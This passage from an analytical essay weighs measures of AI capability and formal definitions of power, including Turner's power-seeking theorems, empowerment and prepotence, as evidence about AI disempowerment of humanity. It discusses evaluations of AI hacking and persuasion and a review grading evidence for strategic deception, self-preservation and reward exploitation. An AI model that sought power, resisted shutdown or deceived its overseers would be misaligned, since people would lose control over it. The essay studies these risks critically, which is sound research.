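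As long as developers keep improving every skill at once, a general score can be a useful proxy for what next year's models will be able to do, whether the gains come from one ability or a hundred separate projects. But if skills improve together only because developers train them all, the score would understate the danger of a model trained for one purpose, like the hypothetical hacker. It could also overstate the danger of a model whose developer had removed its knowledge of dangerous biology and left the rest intact.

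### Skills that rise together but start at different levels

Two skills can be perfectly correlated and still reach dangerous levels years apart. Suppose a system must score 80 on both skills to be a threat, and each score rises by 10 points a year. If the first starts at 60 and the second at 10, the first will reach 80 after two years and the second after seven. A factor analysis would find a single factor throughout, because it is based on how scores vary across models, not on how far each score is from 80.

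*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025, measures levels of ability instead. It uses a standard theory of human intelligence to divide the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten areas, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-5 scored 57%, with close to full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but almost none for storing new long-term memories. A system with that gap would have trouble building up skills over months the way Bostrom's seed AI does.

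The overall score weights ten areas equally, and nobody has shown that they matter equally for gaining power. The score is also for GPT-5, which dates from August 2025. More importantly, the profile mostly describes a model on its own, whereas developers can add software that saves notes and retrieves them later. Such software cannot do everything human memory does, but it can make a gap in memory much less of an obstacle.

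### Network attacks and unfamiliar games

Two results from the spring of 2026 seem to show that AI systems can have some skills while largely lacking others. In March the best official score on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games, was 0.50%. In April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts. If each step had the same independent chance of success, a 30% success rate for the whole attack would require a chance of about 96% per step.

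But the results came from different models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the 0.50%, so the comparison does not show that any one system could attack a network yet fail at a simple game. The scales also differ, because the ARC score squares a measure of efficiency while the AISI figure counts completed attacks. The software that ran the games made it hard for models to retain their own reasoning, so the low score probably overstates the weakness.

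Some of the gap may still have been real. *ARC-AGI-3* rejects the popular description of AI as having "jagged intelligence" and attributes models' uneven abilities to their dependence on existing knowledge and checkable answers. That dependence favours hacking over a game that nobody has seen before. On this account, the first dangerous skills to appear will be those that are easy to practise and check, whether or not they require the least intelligence.

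The gap did not last long, since GPT-6 Astra had largely mastered the games by September. A single comparison in March was a poor guide to whether the two skills would remain separate. A better comparison would give both tests to the same models at the same time and repeat this over several generations.

The AISI result is also limited as evidence about hacking. The model made only ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulation had no active defenders, so it is weak evidence about attacks that people notice and respond to. But agents did reach real organisations' systems in 2026, so the skill is not confined to simulations.

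### Persuasion

In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues at AISI and the University of Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, which are better evidence of persuasion than people's own reports of whether they have changed their minds.

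Persuasion is on most lists of power-conferring tasks, and Carlsmith's threshold is performance better than the best humans. The systems in these experiments come close to that threshold for one form of persuasion. But persuading someone to donate is much easier than persuading an official to hand over authority, especially if colleagues are warning the official against it. The experiments did not test whether a system could keep a group of allies together for years, as a political leader has to.

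### Biology in a real laboratory

Models' knowledge of biological hazards has risen with their general ability, but a model that answers multiple-choice questions correctly may not be able to help someone do the work. A randomised trial tested this in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, all novices, attempted tasks that together modelled the main steps of producing a virus. Of those who could use both language models and the internet, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

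These percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, too few for the trial to have detected a moderate effect. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with the models nearly doubling the completion rate or greatly lowering it. The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it does not show what models from 2026 could do, or how much they would help a trained biologist.

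The trial also measured something different from the AISI tests. In the network attack, the model did the work itself, whereas the model in the laboratory trial could only advise, and the outcome depended on whether a novice understood the advice and had the manual skill to follow it. A model might have all the necessary knowledge and still fail, so the result does not show that a model's biological skill lags behind its hacking skill.

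### What the October 2026 review found

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic look at this evidence. It covers 19 studies of eight properties that writers on loss of control consider important. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study really measured the property, covered all of it, and had findings that would hold outside the experiment.

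They conclude that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports the concern but has serious weaknesses. This is a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of the probability of loss of control.

Six of the eight properties received the same grade: agency, persuasion, strategic deception, self-preservation, exploiting flaws in a reward, and pursuing a goal other than the one intended in training. The evidence on autonomous replication was graded "speculative" because one study supported it and one counted against it. Situational awareness was graded "weakly implausible", mainly because models failed the tests in the best study. Stricter judges would have graded most of the properties as speculative.

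None of the studies gives fully convincing evidence of how models behave in the real world. Several put a model in an artificial crisis or told it to pursue a goal at all costs, so its behaviour may have been a response to the instructions. Uuk and colleagues note that it may be impossible to get better evidence for the most dangerous properties, since no responsible researcher would let a model make a real attempt to escape. The studies also cover only models released up to mid-2025, which excludes Claude Mythos Preview and later models.

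The review provides little evidence on whether the skills occur together. Most of the experiments tested one property at a time, sometimes in different models, and evidence that one model can deceive and another can copy itself does not show that any single model can do both. The properties may also depend on one another. For example, a model that does not realise it is being tested cannot deliberately do badly on the test. Uuk and colleagues decline to combine their grades into a single grade for loss of control, because nobody has a tested theory of how the properties interact.

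Even tests meant to measure separate skills may overlap. Uuk and colleagues mention a test of situational awareness whose results correlated moderately with scores on a test of general knowledge. The models that did well on the situational awareness test may have understood their situation better, or they may just have been better at answering questions.

### What developers' thresholds measure

The leading developers decide when to add safeguards or delay a release by measuring whether a model can do particular tasks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level for biology if it could give novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended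 systems without human help. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also define their thresholds by what a model could do or help someone do, rather than by a score for general intelligence.

Tracking dangerous skills separately makes sense for a company deciding what to do about a particular model. Engineers can work out which safeguard to add from evidence that a model can break into hospital networks, but not from a general score of 150. But a list of skills to track can leave out one that matters. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework and dropped it in 2025, a year before the experiments with debaters and canvassers.

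General measures can still help decide when to test for dangerous skills. Anthropic's policy from October 2024 called for a new round of testing when a model's "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, had grown fourfold. Performance on specific tasks then determined the safeguards. This approach works well if skills tend to improve together, because a large general improvement is then a good reason to expect new dangerous skills. It would miss a model that became much better at hacking through a small amount of specialised training.

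## Definitions of power and control as an alternative

Developers' thresholds describe what a system can do when someone gives it a task. How much it can change in the world also depends on where it runs and what it can access. A superb hacking program is just as skilled on a disconnected computer, but it can affect almost nothing from there. Some researchers have therefore defined influence without mentioning intelligence. The same four tests apply to their definitions: whether a high score implies danger, whether a low score rules it out, whether higher scores go with more danger, and whether anyone can find the score before deployment.

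### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced *empowerment* in 2005. It treats the world as a communication channel and asks how much information an agent could send, through its actions, to its own later observations. In symbols,

empowerment = max I(A; O), over every way of choosing the actions

where A stands for the actions, O for the later observations, and I for the number of bits that one reveals about the other. If nothing is left to chance, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. Four actions with four different results give 2 bits, and four actions with the same result give 0. Chance reduces the figure. Two buttons that each have the other's effect one time in ten give only about 0.53 bits. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, stresses that only potential influence counts, so the agent need not do any of the things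 it could do.

The definition mentions no goal, so calculating an AI system's empowerment doesn't require knowing what the system wants. Empowerment does depend on the system's surroundings, and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats it as a property of the interface between an agent and its environment. For example, connecting the hacking program to the internet could raise its empowerment enormously without changing its code. This dependence is helpful to a company deciding what to connect, but it means that a premise about what AI systems will be able to do would also have to specify what they can access.

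Empowerment ranks agents by power poorly because it counts the results they can produce without weighting them by importance. Someone with 100 light switches has 100 bits of empowerment, while someone who alone decides whether to launch a nuclear missile has one. An agent with a low score can still be dangerous, because empowerment includes only influence that the agent can observe. In an example from *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024), a robot can push a box but cannot sense where the box is, so pushing it adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. A program that wiped a distant hospital's records and received no reply would likewise gain no empowerment.

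The single-agent version in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) lets researchers use a "sensor" to select the parts of the future an agent seeks to control. Someone worried about takeover could include power grids and armies and exclude the lights, but would first need to know which parts of the world confer power. Empowerment is also difficult to calculate. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls the calculation "notoriously expensive" and notes that researchers often have to settle for an approximation, even in artificial worlds far simpler than a national economy.

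### Achievable value over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They represent each goal by a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state of the environment, and average over many such functions:

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, R is a reward function drawn at random, γ is the discount rate, and V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent could obtain under R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

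Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and a patient agent can reach any of n end states and stay there forever. It will choose the one with the highest reward, which averages n/(n + 1), so POWER is 1/2 with one reachable end state, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three.

With 99 end states, POWER is 0.99, and a billion more would add less than 0.01. With this choice of goals, a system with 100 options and one that could remake the planet would have nearly the same score. If each goal were instead satisfied by a single state out of a million, POWER would grow in proportion to the number of reachable states. Turner and colleagues point out that some choices of goals even give the highest POWER to being shut down.

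POWER avoids some problems with empowerment. Empowerment requires choosing how many steps ahead to look, and Turner and colleagues give a small environment where the answer depends on whether that number is odd or even. They accept that an adjusted version of empowerment might handle such cases.

More strangely, POWER assumes that the agent acts optimally. Some lottery ticket will win, so some policy wins the lottery, but nobody would say that an ordinary buyer has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest replacing the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows. Their example has five end states, two of which can each be reached only by a single action hidden among an astronomically large number of useless actions. An agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. Once it learns to reach the three easy end states, its POWER rises to 3/4, and if it learned to reach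 all five, its POWER would be 5/6.

In this example, the agent's position stays the same and only its knowledge changes. This version of POWER therefore depends on both ability and opportunity, and most arguments about disempowerment require both. If the quick learner studied hacking for a month, its POWER score would rise, but its score for hacking on Chollet's measure would fall. But calculating this version of POWER for a real system would require a model of the world, a list of goals with their probabilities, and a good idea of what the system would do to pursue each goal.

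### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues also prove that, in certain environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. "Most" here refers to the versions of a reward function produced by shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. An action tends to be optimal if, for every reward function, it is optimal under at least as many of these versions as the alternative is.

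For example, an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a building and stay permanently in one of two rooms. The three end states carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3, which can be assigned in six ways. In four of these, the 3 goes to a room, so staying on is best. With 1,000 rooms, shutdown would be best in one of every 1,001 assignments.

The theorem requires a symmetry in which the futures that follow one action contain a copy of the futures that follow the other, so that swapping states in pairs would turn the smaller set into part of the larger one. In the example, swapping shutdown with the first room does this. The agent must also have no other way to reach either set of futures. Few realistic environments have such exact symmetry, so Turner and colleagues prove a second theorem for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. It compares only the states or cycles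 where the agent could end up, so the routes to them need not match.

In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a ghost's touch leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings open. Survival is therefore the better choice under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

An agent does not have to gather as much power as it can on the way to its goal. In another small environment, one path leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The lower-POWER path is still optimal for two-thirds of randomly drawn goals, because it leads more directly to the best end states for those goals.

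Real systems do not always act optimally, and in 2022 Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results to agents that need not do so. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the extension covers "retargetable" decision-makers, whose objective someone could replace with another from the same family without changing how they make decisions. The result still concerns how many goals in the family lead to power-seeking, and it does not determine what an agent with a particular goal will do.

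### Whether the theorems predict anything

Turner has been cautious about his results. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he softened an early description of them because one of the relationships he had proved was "a bit tautological". He and his colleagues state in their paper that the theorems do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and in most real tasks they cannot observe everything relevant. Designers also try to choose good rewards, so the shuffled versions are not equally likely. Turner's argument that a system trained on reward need not want reward, discussed earlier in connection with Cohen, further weakens the link between the theorems and trained systems.

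David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems do not adequately support the argument that AI will disempower humanity. He notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he has other values too. The argument for disempowerment must show that AI systems would want power enough to accept humanity's ruin in order to get it. The theorems mainly concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents would also accumulate resources at everyone else's expense.

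One of Thorstad's objections replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal under most reward functions. In the example with two rooms, a Dreamland of five states would hold the highest reward in five-sevenths of the shuffled versions. Developers could then make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to how the agent will behave.

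A defender could reply that most goals are about the outside world, so differences between outside states matter to an agent and differences within Dreamland do not. This is plausible, but it assumes something about what agents want, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed to need few such assumptions.

Thorstad also doubts that shuffling a system's goals shows which goals training might have given it. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives the values of a robber, but that does not mean he could easily have had them. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do creates many more criminal value functions without making him any more likely to have one. He thinks the same would be true of a system with reasonable moral learning, and reports that GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to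 speed up cancer research. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do, but he does not need it to show that the frequency of bad goals among all possible goals is not the probability that training will produce one.

### Why power has no complete ranking

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends a more modest version of the idea. Tarsney defines an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. An agent clearly gains power if it can do everything it could do before and something else as well. Tarsney proves that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is more likely than not to choose such a gain, and that it may accept some risk to get it. Staying alive is an example, since a surviving agent can usually still choose to do nothing, as if it were dead, but can also act.

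But most real choices involve giving something up. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two powers. A *veto* lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the others equally likely. A *boost* lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table shows the expected value of each power to two agents, if good outcomes are worth 1 and bad ones 0.

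| Agent | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Finds every outcome good except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Finds every outcome bad except one | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent should take the veto, and the second should take the boost. Tarsney generalises this example to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which of two situations an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Any measure that reduces power to a single number will therefore rank some pairs of situations in a way that depends on assumptions about goals.

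The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, which is at least as good as any other position whatever the agent wants. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the tendency to seek power is a better guide to the behaviour of systems with a good chance of near-absolute power than to systems surrounded by strong rivals. Carlsmith's argument therefore needs the capability premise to make the general argument about motives informative, as well as to show that a bid for control could succeed.

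One agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. If any one of them suggested a topping, the others would agree, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes a contest when people want different things and will not defer to each other, so we cannot tell how much control people have lost just by measuring what an AI system can do.

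### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power*, from 2008, starts from what an agent achieves. One lists the possible outcomes in order of the agent's preferences, then counts how many are at least as good as the one that happened. In bits,

optimisation power = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

An agent that gets one of its 1,000 most preferred outcomes out of a million has about 10 bits of optimization power. This directly measures what Yudkowsky and Soares later called steering. The score depends on results in a real environment, so it falls if people successfully resist the agent and leave it with a worse outcome.

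Optimization power, measured in bits, is no better than empowerment at ranking dangers. A machine built to turn 100 coins heads up hits one outcome in 2¹⁰⁰ when it succeeds, and so scores 100 bits. A system with the goal of ruling a country might succeed with far fewer bits, depending on how many of the possible outcomes leave it in charge. A single result can also be luck, since someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in 14 million scores almost 24 bits without any skill.

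Some readers of the essay wanted the measure to reflect how an agent gets its results. In *how to measure optimisation power*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant responds to the complaint that the measure leaves out computing time and memory. They argue that it already counts these, because a system that spent all its time calculating and never achieved anything would score zero. This accounts for resource use that prevents success, but does not distinguish a success that used few resources from one that used many, and Karnofsky's argument depends on systems being cheap enough to run in enormous numbers. A participant in *measuring optimization power* points out that a program can now play draughts perfectly by a fixed procedure, and suggests that the game would therefore require no optimisation power. Chollet might agree that such a program shows no intelligence, but it still beats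 its opponents.

In a laboratory, an evaluator can apply the measure by assigning the system a goal and seeing how well it does. The measure would be most valuable for a system with hidden goals that is about to be deployed, but it is hardest to use there because nobody knows the system's order of preferences or what the outcome will be.

### Prepotence

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) call an AI technology *prepotent* if deploying it would have an impact at least as great as humanity's own and humanity could not stop it. The definition applies to technologies as well as to single agents, so many small programs could be prepotent together.

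"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" argues that AI need not be human-level, general or superintelligent to threaten humanity's existence, and that AI could conceivably cause human extinction without ever reasoning in a fully general way. The definition of prepotence fits this view because it does not specify how a technology produces its effects. However, the definition does not settle whether a narrow technology could be prepotent, because withstanding people's attempts to stop it might still require some part of the system to adapt.

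Prepotence comes closer than the other definitions to being sufficient for disempowerment. Critch and Krueger treat misalignment as a separate property, so a prepotent technology could have effects that people liked. Even then, people would have lost the ability to reject changes as large as everything humanity has done so far.

Whether prepotence is necessary depends on what "could" covers. For a long time a united humanity could probably halt gradual disempowerment, but competing firms and states that do not trust one another might never halt it. If "could" covers anything people might achieve by acting together, AI would become prepotent only late in the process, after people had lost much of their influence.

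The definition of prepotence also sets a single threshold and does not rank the systems below it. It is very hard to tell in advance whether a technology crosses that threshold, and one of the dangerous scenarios Critch and Krueger list is unrecognised prepotence. The premise "AI will be prepotent" comes close to assuming the conclusion. Anyone who doubted that AI could defeat humanity would ask what abilities would make it unstoppable, and the answer would have to mention something like hacking, strategy or the capacity to learn.

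### Measuring what people keep

One can measure the power of the people who deal with an AI system rather than the power of the system itself. Earlier experiments cited by Turner and colleagues suggest that an agent's behaviour depends on how it is set to affect that power. Game characters that minimised a human player's empowerment became adversaries, and in other work, agents that maximised it became helpful.

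Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how such measures can go wrong. They compare a person's empowerment with *individual power*, a measure by Heitzig and Potham that depends on the probability C(g) that the person would attain a goal g if they pursued it:

individual power = log₂ [C(g₁)^ζ + C(g₂)^ζ + …]

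The exponent ζ is greater than 1 in the original version, which rewards reliability. With ζ = 2, being certain to achieve two of four goals gives 1 bit, while a 50% chance of achieving each of the four gives 0. A third quantity, *goal revelation*, is how much an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. In one example, a person might have any of four goals and is using three different control panels.

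| Control panel | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four buttons, each of which achieves the goal on its label | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| The same buttons, rewired so that each achieves a different goal | 2 bits | 2 bits | Minus infinity |
| 100 switches for lights that have nothing to do with any goal | 100 bits | 0 bits | Minus infinity |

An assistant that tried to maximise the person's empowerment would choose the lights. One that maximised goal revelation could not tell the rewired panel from the working one. The person might eventually work out the new wiring and regain control, but until then the loss shows up only in individual power. In simulations of random environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that the three measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

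They also propose a way to monitor how much power users keep in a deployed system. It compares how often users get what they are pursuing with how often they would have gotten it by chance, and both rates can be estimated from logs. But they do not recommend any of the measures as a safe objective, and they mention that an assistant could raise such a score by influencing which goals count. Their model contains one person and one machine, while disempowerment is a loss by humanity as a whole. "Multi-Agent Empowerment" likewise notes that the usual single-agent formula does not extend directly to interacting agents.

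A person can also lose control of what happens while keeping their abilities. *Who's in Charge?* points out that situational disempowerment, which it studies, can happen this way. Privacy rules limited its analysis to single conversations, so it can detect one such episode but not a decline over years.

For whole societies, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of GDP that goes to AI, separately from labour and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount it spends without supervision. They would also track the share of popular culture that people create and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand the law. Governments could start collecting some of these figures now, although Kulveit and colleagues admit there is often no outside standard to compare them with.

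All these figures are proxies, and they could mislead in either direction. Humans would have more control over a company where AI made 80% of the decisions but shareholders regularly overruled it than over one where AI made 30% and nobody could reverse them. Sienicki and Sienicki describe effective human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, based on people's practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. They offer the scale as shorthand, not a working measurement. Even an accurate score of 0 would not show that the loss of agency was permanent. A more direct test would be a drill in which people try to take back a function from AI for a week.
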